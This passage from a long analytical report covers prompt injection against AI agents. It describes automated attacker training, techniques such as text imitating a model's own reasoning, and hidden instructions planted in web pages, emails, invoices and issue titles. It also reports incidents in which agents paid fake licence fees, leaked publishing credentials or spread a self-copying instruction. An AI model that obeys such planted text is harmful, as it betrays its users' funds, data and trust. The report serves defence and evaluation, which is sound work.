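2. The attacker tries texts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits one.
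3. Automatic checks reject the text if it changes anything a real outsider could not change.
4. The defender reads the text and continues with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In a smaller experiment with direct injections, defenders trained this way resisted unfamiliar attacks better than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn. OpenAI also found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and that using several defenders with different weaknesses led it to vary its attacks more. The full run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it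 the largest safety training run that any company had described.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and tried to measure whether the resistance was general. It trained on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from the 2025 public competition and succeeded in under 4% of attempts. The largest gain was against direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had no training against GPT-Red or its precursors, resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

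GPT-5.6 has clearly learned more than how to recognize particular attack texts, since it resisted many attacks stronger than any in its training set. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both the training and most of these tests, so the tests provide less evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists attackers who use different methods.

Results on human-written attacks are mixed. GPT-5.6 withstood all the human attacks from the 2025 competition except one, which OpenAI attributed to a grading error. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, however, Anthropic found GPT-5.6 Sol barely more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic is a competitor, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 against a precursor of GPT-Red, which left less room for improvement. Even so, a model that had newly learned a general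 rule about sources should have improved more.

OpenAI describes robustness as "far from solved" in its paper. Up to half of the attacks in its held-out sets succeeded, although labelling and grading errors account for some of these. GPT-Red has had less training with images and with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. OpenAI also accepts that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

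### More attacks or more kinds of attack

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. Two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run against the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

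He and his colleagues suspected that PISmith had mostly reworded the same few attacks. They built a third tool, PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and earns extra reward for a technique new to its collection. They then repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when nobody was attacking. The table shows how often the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks worked, as a percentage of 40 test tasks.

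| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but each task is worth 2.5 points, so two of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one task each. Only the first row has a large gap. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Both models in the comparison were trained, so it does not show that training on repetitive attacks is worse than no training.

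The evidence that variety helps is stronger. PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defence in every row and were the most numerous, at 8,299 for Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm in itself. To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model judge how well the techniques in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. He and colleagues have not checked the model's judgements against human ones, and they do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

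PIPETTE also includes a training method that teaches the agent to check for attempts to redirect it and to check whether each planned action serves what the user authorised. This is close to role perception, because a web page can supply information for the user's task but cannot authorise a new one. With the complete method, attackers that had about 250 attempts per task succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on which of three models they attacked. Their success rate against one of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 92.5% to 10%.

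He et al. also tested how much the checks contributed. Under one unfamiliar attack, training Qwen3-4B without the checks reduced the attack's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57%, and adding them reduced it to 2.38%. The checks had a larger effect on the user's own tasks, raising the share completed under attack from about 45% to 57%. In this experiment, training on varied attacks provided most of the resistance, while reasoning helped the agent complete the user's tasks. However, the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and DeepMind's results suggest that a stronger one could do much better.

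### How a model judges who is speaking

Success rates alone cannot show whether a model has learned role perception, so Ye and colleagues examined what happens inside models when a text's style conflicts with its role tag.

In one experiment, an agent with access to a file of secrets was asked to summarise a web page. Some pages contained an ordinary injected command to send the file away. Others added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time, except against gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model tested. Both versions arrived under the same tool tag, so a model that judged text by its tag should have rejected both. The low rates against ordinary injections must therefore have depended largely on recognising a familiar kind of attack.

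A related test isolated the effect of style in chat attacks meant to get harmful answers. Another model rewrote the imitation reasoning to keep its argument but remove phrasing typical of the target model, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

Ye and colleagues studied how models represent the source of a text by using probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They made five copies of each passage of ordinary web text and put each copy inside a different role tag, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer or tool output. Because the text was the same in all five copies, a probe could learn only how the tags changed the model's internal state.

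They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, and averaged the probability that its reasoning passages were the model's own reasoning:

| Tags on the conversation | Probability that the passages are the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags on everything | 85% |

When all the text was in user tags, the probe gave only a 2% probability that these passages came from the user. The style of the text almost completely outweighed the tag, an effect Ye and colleagues call role confusion. They found a similar effect in other models when text in a user's style arrived under a tool tag, as it usually does in indirect injection.

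Role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues measured it in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, before the model had written anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of cases in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. This correlation could have another cause, but the rewriting test supports their explanation, because removing the style removed most of the effect.

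Role confusion may help explain why thinking has had mixed results against prompt injection. A model that mistakes outside text for its own reasoning already trusts the conclusion in that text, and with further thinking may build on that conclusion without checking it. This could have contributed to Opus 4.8's poor browser results with thinking on, but Anthropic's figures do not show whether it did.

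The models in these experiments are older than GPT-5.6, which resists nearly all the imitation reasoning in OpenAI's direct injection test. OpenAI may have taught GPT-5.6 to identify the source of text by its tags, or the model may have learned to recognise imitation reasoning from the many examples GPT-Red supplied. Probes could help distinguish these explanations. If training had fixed role perception, probes would classify text in the style of the model's reasoning as tool output when it arrived under a tool tag. OpenAI could run that test on GPT-5.6, but outsiders can run it only on models with open weights, such as the ones He and colleagues trained.

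## What a run of failed attacks shows

Failed attacks can't prove that no attack exists, but they can show that attacks of a certain kind rarely work. How much they show depends on how many attempts were made, how similar the attempts were, and who made them.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attacks then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long run of failures would be a strange coincidence if *p* were large, so the run is evidence against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves

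(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at 3/*n*. After 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could be anything from zero to about 1%. The table applies the rule to three unbroken runs of failures that optimists can cite.

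| Test | What failed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with auto mode, browser | 129 scenarios | 2.3% |
| Claude models in auto mode, Trajectory Labs | 720 attempts | 0.42% |
| The same test, counted by scenario | 72 scenarios | 4.2% |
| Irarrázaval's email assistant | 6,000 attempts | 0.05% |

The browser figure is an upper bound on the share of scenarios that would be broken within ten attempts, because the red-teamers had ten attempts at each. It is also too loose to distinguish Opus 5 from its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic recorded one successful attack against Opus 4.8 in 1,290 attempts with auto mode on. One broken scenario in 129 gives an upper bound of 3.7%, compared with 2.3% for none, so Opus 5's zero successes are weak evidence that the newer model made the protected product safer.

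### How many trials there really were

The rule assumes independent trials, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If an agent ignores an injection because the task gives it no reason to use the attacker's tool, nine more attempts at that scenario will probably fail for the same reason and add very little. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such clusters:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

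Here *m* is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the Trajectory Labs test, *m* was 10. The 720 attempts count as 720 independent trials if ρ is 0, about 195 if it is 0.3, and 72 if it is 1. The corresponding upper bounds are 0.42%, 1.5% and 4.2%. ρ cannot be estimated from a run with no successes, so the cautious choice is to count each scenario as one trial.

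The 6,000 emails came from about 2,000 people. Counting people instead of emails triples the bound to 0.15%, which is still low. But everyone attacked the same assistant, with one set of instructions and one file of secrets. For predicting how a different assistant would do, the sample size is one, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

### Attackers outside the sample

The probability *p* depends on the attacker as well as the model, so the bound holds only for attackers like those tested. In DeepMind's study, the attacker built on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in none of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, which gives an upper bound of 3% on *p*, but the attacker built on Argon itself succeeded in 13.

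The jump was larger in an older test, in which CAISI attacked a Claude model from October 2024. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so the attackers did not need to know the exact setting in advance.

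He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on one small model under a range of defences. Averaged across the defences, the success rate of the most successful attack against each was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that difference may come from the choice of test cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases they had picked for being vulnerable.

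Even a perfect score against an adaptive attacker may not last. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the attacker Shade never succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario when Opus 4.5 operated a computer with thinking on. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and said it would develop stronger attacks. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 scenarios, so the true share of scenarios in which Shade could succeed might be as high as about 20%, even though it made thousands of attempts. VentureBeat reported that in the next system card, three months later, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. The increase could come from a weaker model, a stronger attacker or both.

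### Why repeated attempts gain less than the formula predicts

Published results usually fall well short of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula for at least one success in *k* independent attempts.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
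| Opus 4.5, coding, thinking on | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason, as Nguyen and colleagues warned, is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the expected share of broken scenarios is

the average over *i* of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*,

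and for more than one attempt this is always lower than the formula with a single average rate, unless all the rates are equal.

A simple invented case reproduces, to within a percentage point, the three success rates that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7%, and an attacker succeeds in 34% of scenarios within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

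In that fit, attacks on 37% of the scenarios never succeed, however long the attacker keeps trying. If they instead succeeded once in 5,000 attempts, the share of all scenarios broken after 100 attempts would rise only from 63% to about 64%, but 10,000 attempts would break about 95%. A test with 100 attempts can't tell these two cases apart, so nobody should extend the curve far beyond the number of attempts testers made.

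The same low rate per attempt can come from many vulnerable scenarios or from just one. Two of Anthropic's results for Opus 5, with thinking on and no safeguards, have almost the same rate:

| Setting | Success per attempt | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | about 45 of 8,000 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | about 15 of 2,800 | 1 of 14 |

In computer use, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. A developer could investigate that scenario, whereas the coding weaknesses are more widespread. This contrast is less certain than it looks, because one break in 14 is compatible with a true share of vulnerable scenarios anywhere from almost zero to about a third.

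The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added its probes to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Chance probably explains most of that, so a difference of two or three scenarios is weak evidence of a real change.

### A billion page visits

Companies run agents far more often than anyone tests them. If attacks hijack an agent on one page visit in a million, a billion visits will produce about 1,000 hijackings. A tester who made 6,000 visits to similar pages would have a 99.4% chance of seeing no hijackings. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes three million independent visits without a failure, which is 500 times the number of trials in the email challenge.

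Most pages contain no attack, so the hijacking rate per visit can be much lower than the rate per attack. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. If agents' visits resembled that scan, they would encounter an injection on roughly 10,000 of a billion visits. They would have to obey about a tenth of those injections to reach 1,000 hijackings. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, and at that rate there would be about 20 hijackings.

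Real agents don't visit pages at random, though, and attackers can put injections on pages that agents are likely to visit. The share of pages with injections will also grow if the attacks become profitable.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test records the same failure for an injected text that had a 1% chance of working and one that had a one-in-a-billion chance, although the first is a warning that the attack could work if repeated. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these underlying probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested.

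They begin by measuring the probability *p* that each query in a sample produces the unwanted behaviour. For one exact output, a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can multiply them together without waiting for the output to occur. Each probability then becomes a score,

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record, suggests that the highest scores follow a regular pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the highest scores in the sample and extend it, so the score of the worst query rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of queries.

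Suppose the most dangerous of 100 injected texts has one chance in 100 million of working, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one in 10,000. If *p* is the most dangerous text's chance of working, this tenfold increase in the number of texts halves −ln *p*. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the most dangerous of 10,000 texts will have one chance in 100 of working, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have one in ten. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 texts once would almost certainly have seen only failures.

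Jones and colleagues' forecasts stayed accurate for up to 1,000 times more queries than they had tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The method assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the sample and that the line stays straight. Prompt injection easily violates the first assumption, because an attacker who revises each text after seeing the result is no longer drawing from that source. Reasoning models are also harder to test, because the chance of a harmful action depends on what the model writes while thinking. The tester therefore has to average over many runs instead of multiplying one set of token probabilities.

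*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024) takes on a related problem, which is to estimate how often a model produces a rare output when its inputs come from a known distribution *D*. One of its methods is importance sampling. The tester searches for inputs likely to cause the output, draws from a distribution *q* that favours them, and corrects for the bias:

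Pr[failure under *D*] = the average under *q* of *F*(*x*) × *D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

*F*(*x*) is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise. If the search makes some kind of input 1,000 times as common as under *D*, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other method, activation extrapolation, requires no failures. The tester fits a probability distribution to the numbers the model computes on ordinary inputs and works out how far into the tail the rare output lies.

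Wu and Hilton tested both methods on transformers, the usual design for language models, with only one to four layers. They estimated the probabilities of outputs that occur between about one time in 100,000 and one in a billion, and checked the estimates by running about four billion random inputs. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

Applying this to an agent on the open web would be much harder. Nobody can write down *D* for the pages an agent will read, and importance sampling gives too low an estimate if the search misses a whole class of dangerous inputs. An attacker also changes *D* on purpose. A text that would turn up by accident once in a billion pages becomes common once someone discovers that it works and starts posting it.

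### When the search is weak

A search can also fail because the searcher is bad at finding attacks. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that a working attack exists. An unsuccessful search should lower that estimate only to 78% if the searcher would miss such an attack nine times out of ten, but to 29% if the searcher would miss it one time in ten.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested a new method that trains a model to behave as it would have if an injection were not there. On AgentDojo, the method cut the success rate of fixed attacks against an open-weight Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, which learns from a reward for each successful attack. With most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so it gave no indication of which attempts came closer to succeeding, and PISmith had nothing to learn from.

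Dhouib and colleagues left those runs out of their results, though many researchers would have reported them as zero attack success. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks. Their other figures support that decision, because fixed attacks had succeeded at least occasionally on AgentDojo against every combination of model and defence in the paper. Working attacks therefore existed even where PISmith found none.

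Testers can check a searcher by running it on a system they know to be weak. PISmith had done well against a small Qwen model in another study, so it works against at least some models. But passing such a check doesn't guarantee that the searcher can break a stronger system. DeepMind's attacker built on Gemini 3.7 Flash broke 87 of 100 scenarios against an older Gemini model but found nothing against Argon.

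### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a low attack success rate only if the report gives enough detail about the test:

- The attacker. The report should name the people or the model behind the attacks, what they knew, and whether they practised on this system, with its safeguards on, or on an older one. It should also give the same attacker's results against a weaker system.
- The number of scenarios, the attempts at each, and the successes in each. An average alone hides whether one scenario failed often or many failed rarely. With only 28 scenarios in the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts could come from a single scenario that falls about half the time. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on that benchmark in September 2026, but at such low rates the ranking may turn on one or two scenarios.
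- How the testers chose the attacks. Anthropic warned that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark were not directly comparable with the others, because entrants had developed some of the attacks on that model.
- Whether the model read the attack. An agent that gets lost before it opens the hostile page has resisted nothing. In its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore counted only the attacks that each model encountered.
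- The harm each attack would do. When CAISI looked at five attack goals separately, running a malicious program was among those that succeeded often, and stealing a user's files was among those that succeeded less. The average success rate would be the same if the harmless goals had been the easy ones.
- How much of the user's work the agent still finished under attack. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, a filter called PromptGuard 2 cut successful attacks on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 16.1%, but completed tasks also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.
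- An upper bound wherever the result is zero, with the unit it counts. "No successes in 72 scenarios, so probably fewer than 4.2% would fall to this attacker in ten attempts" tells a buyer much more than "0%".

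## What attacks on deployed agents show

Laboratory tests can only predict what will happen to users. Whether prompt injection is solved in ordinary use depends on how many people it harms, and few victims are known. Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, reported only a handful of confirmed victims as of May. Addison works for Darktrace, which sells email security and has no commercial reason to understate the threat. Most published attacks are either attempts with unknown outcomes or demonstrations by researchers.

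### A top risk with few recorded incidents

In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone.

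The ranking gives 75% of the weight to a vote among security practitioners and 25% to incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote and the data also disagreed about misinformation, but in the opposite direction, since practitioners placed it near the bottom and it ranked near the top in the incident data.

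OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that developers work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) treats the low count as proof that the defences work. The data can't show that, because they leave out failed attacks and unreported successes. The count may also miss injections recorded under other categories. For example, an injection that leaks private data could be recorded under sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second.

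### What people plant on web pages and in emails

Researchers at Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, and published their findings in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. They looked for wording typical of injections, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, requests to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

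The malicious group still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A search for familiar wording will also miss unfamiliar attacks, and the archive leaves out most social media.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarmed in *Fooling AI Agents*. In March 2026 the team described live pages designed to trigger payments or destroy data, and a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. But the team knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a deployed ad checker. It graded attacks by the attacker's goal because defenders can rarely see which attacks work.

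Legitimate businesses plant instructions too. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Like pasted text, it reaches the model with the user's authority.

Attacks on email usually target the spam filter. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, found that attackers mostly pad a fraudulent message with hidden harmless text, such as an old newsletter or a passage from a romance novel, so that an AI filter misjudges it. This padding contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection under a narrow definition. The familiar kind of prompt injection, which orders a model to do something else, made up less than 1% of what they saw. Wescott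 told IT Brew that he had counted "a few dozen" cases of padding in one week but had not seen it work.

By October some attackers were also targeting agents. Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign that included an injection for AI agents that read email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) recounts that the invoices were for about $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. The attackers had added the hidden instruction to an ordinary invoice scam, and the human recipient saw only the fake invoice.

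### Two campaigns and a test of 26 models

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two live campaigns. One used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The site contained hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the visible page carried the same offer for human programmers. The other campaign used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat the site as DeBank's official address.

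Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it on 26 models. The agent had no spending limit and no real money. It paid for the licence key when running on four older or cheaper models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether a model accepted the fake DeBank site depended on what else it had read. No model accepted the fake when it also had the real site for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it saw other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake.

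These results come from Zscaler's own agent in a sandbox, and Zscaler identified no victim, though it describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam requested, so Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, still attributes financial losses to the campaigns, so incident records can overstate harm as well as miss it.

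### A tampered release of Cline

The best-documented harm occurred in February 2026 and involved Cline, a coding agent. Its developers used a second agent, built on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on their public code repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could hijack the sorting agent and expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. He published the finding on 9 February after getting no response from the developers.

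Eight days later, someone published a tampered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent from the email challenge, without asking. It stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Willison points out that the attacker could have done something much more dangerous.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in the title of a problem report, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the credentials. If the attacker did get in through an injection, that one attack reached thousands of machines whose owners had never used the hijacked agent, yet a count of incidents would include it only once.

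### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers break deployed products much more often than criminals are known to. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets. In April, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) described a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Text in the description line of a €0.02 transfer could make the bank's assistant show the recipient a convincing phishing message.

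A self-copying instruction in Word documents drew the most attention. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid an instruction in a document that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, used as source material. Copilot altered the text it was drafting and copied the instruction into the new document, which could then affect the next one. In the demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report.

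Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March. A new version in April blocked the attack's original wording but not a reworded one. On 14 July Microsoft moved the product to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had got past that too. He went public after 144 days but withheld the exact wording. The case is a proof of concept, not a widespread attack, but it shows that one determined person could defeat successive fixes to a widely used product.

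### Four explanations for the low count

The number of incidents on record is the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = *A* × *s* × *d* × *r*

Here *A* is the number of attacks that agents read, *s* is the share that succeed, *d* is the share of successes that someone detects, and *r* is the share of detected successes that reach a public database. Very different values of these variables can produce the same count, as these invented figures show.

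| Main reason for the low count | Attacks read | Succeed | Detected | Reported | Successful attacks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models resist | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Few attackers try | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Successes go unnoticed | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.05% | 20% | 100,000 | 10 |

If **model resistance** is the main reason, companies' logs should contain many competent attacks that agents read and ignored, and the successful attacks should be concentrated on weaker models. Zscaler's test fits this explanation, since 22 of the 26 models did not pay. But researchers keep breaking deployed products, so resistance can't be the whole explanation. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models. Anthropic's laboratory results suggest the opposite for its own models.

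There may be few incidents because few criminals attempt attacks. If so, logs should contain few competent attacks, and incidents should rise as agents gain access to more money and data. Google's survey supports this explanation. Google reasons that such attacks used to be difficult and that a hijacked system often could not do much. Bertiger and Wescott expect few attacks on agents that manage mailboxes until more people use these agents. Attacks may become more common, since Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for them.

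**Attackers have easier options.** This would also lead to few attempts, but they would increase for different reasons. Criminals would switch to agents when deceiving people stopped being profitable, or add an injection to an existing fraud if it cost almost nothing. The October invoices and the fake software library both fit this explanation, because each targeted people and agents at once.

**Successful attacks may go unnoticed.** If so, most known incidents should be conspicuous, and a close look at ordinary sessions should turn up others. People noticed the Cline attack because the tampered release was public. They might never notice a biased recommendation or a wrong figure in a report. This explanation works less well for stolen money, because victims usually notice the loss eventually.

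Few harms from prompt injection have been reported, and the public evidence suggests that the main reason is a shortage of skilled attempts. Surveys have found mostly crude injections, while skilled researchers still succeed against real products. A shortage of attempts is less reassuring than strong resistance would be, because attackers can change their minds faster than companies can replace their software. For harms that leave no obvious trace, the low count is very weak evidence of how often they occur.

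### What data would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would be logs from companies that run agents. A company could draw a random sample of sessions in which an agent read an injection and check what the agent did next. That would give *A* and *s* directly, at least for injections the company can recognise. Companies could also plant decoy passwords where their agents can read them, because any attempt to use one would reveal a theft that nobody had noticed.

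Addison reports that the number of Darktrace customers with signs of possible injection attempts has risen 90% since late 2025. Darktrace's scores only flag suspicious text and can't confirm that each case was an attempt. If attempts keep rising and harm does not, low interest among criminals becomes a weaker explanation for the level of harm.

Bug bounties measure how hard a product is to break when skilled people have a reason to try. A rising price for a working attack would be evidence of resistance, but the number of payouts is a poor measure because a working attack can go unpaid. Willison recounts that Ayush Paul, a researcher who extracted personal details through a loophole in Claude's web tool, received nothing because Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Bounties also don't measure how many criminals are trying to attack a product.

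Requiring companies to report incidents would raise *r*, the share of detected successes that become public. If the count jumped after such a rule took effect, that would mean companies had been keeping incidents to themselves. If it didn't, the other explanations would remain open, since a company can't report an attack it never noticed. The reports would need to name the model and safeguards involved, and to separate attempts, demonstrations and losses, to avoid repeating the confusion over the Zscaler campaigns.

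Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster in coding-agent security comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.

### The models people actually use

Even complete incident data would cover a mixture of models. Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6. Other products run on cheaper or open-weight models, some of which failed in nearly every scenario against DeepMind's strongest attacker.

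Weak models can account for most of the harm even if they read only a small share of the attacks. Suppose 90% of the attacks that agents read reach a model that fails 0.2% of the time, and 10% reach one that fails 20% of the time. The overall success rate is then 2.18%, about eleven times the better model's rate, and the weaker model accounts for 92% of the successes. Zscaler's result of 4 in 26 doesn't show what share of attacks reach weak models in practice, because it counts each model once, however many people use it.

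## Why the possible inputs cannot all be tested

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that checking every possible input proves a program correct, which can be done when the set of inputs is small. FIDES can reduce an email to a yes or a no before anything reaches its planner, so a developer could test both answers for a given task. An agent that reads the email itself could receive any text, and there are far too many possible texts to test.

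### Counting the texts

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the company's open-weight models. With about 200,000 choices at each position, there are about 200,000ⁿ possible texts of *n* tokens. For a short paragraph of 100 tokens, that is about 10⁵³⁰ possible texts.

Imagine a machine that runs a trillion (10¹²) tests a second.

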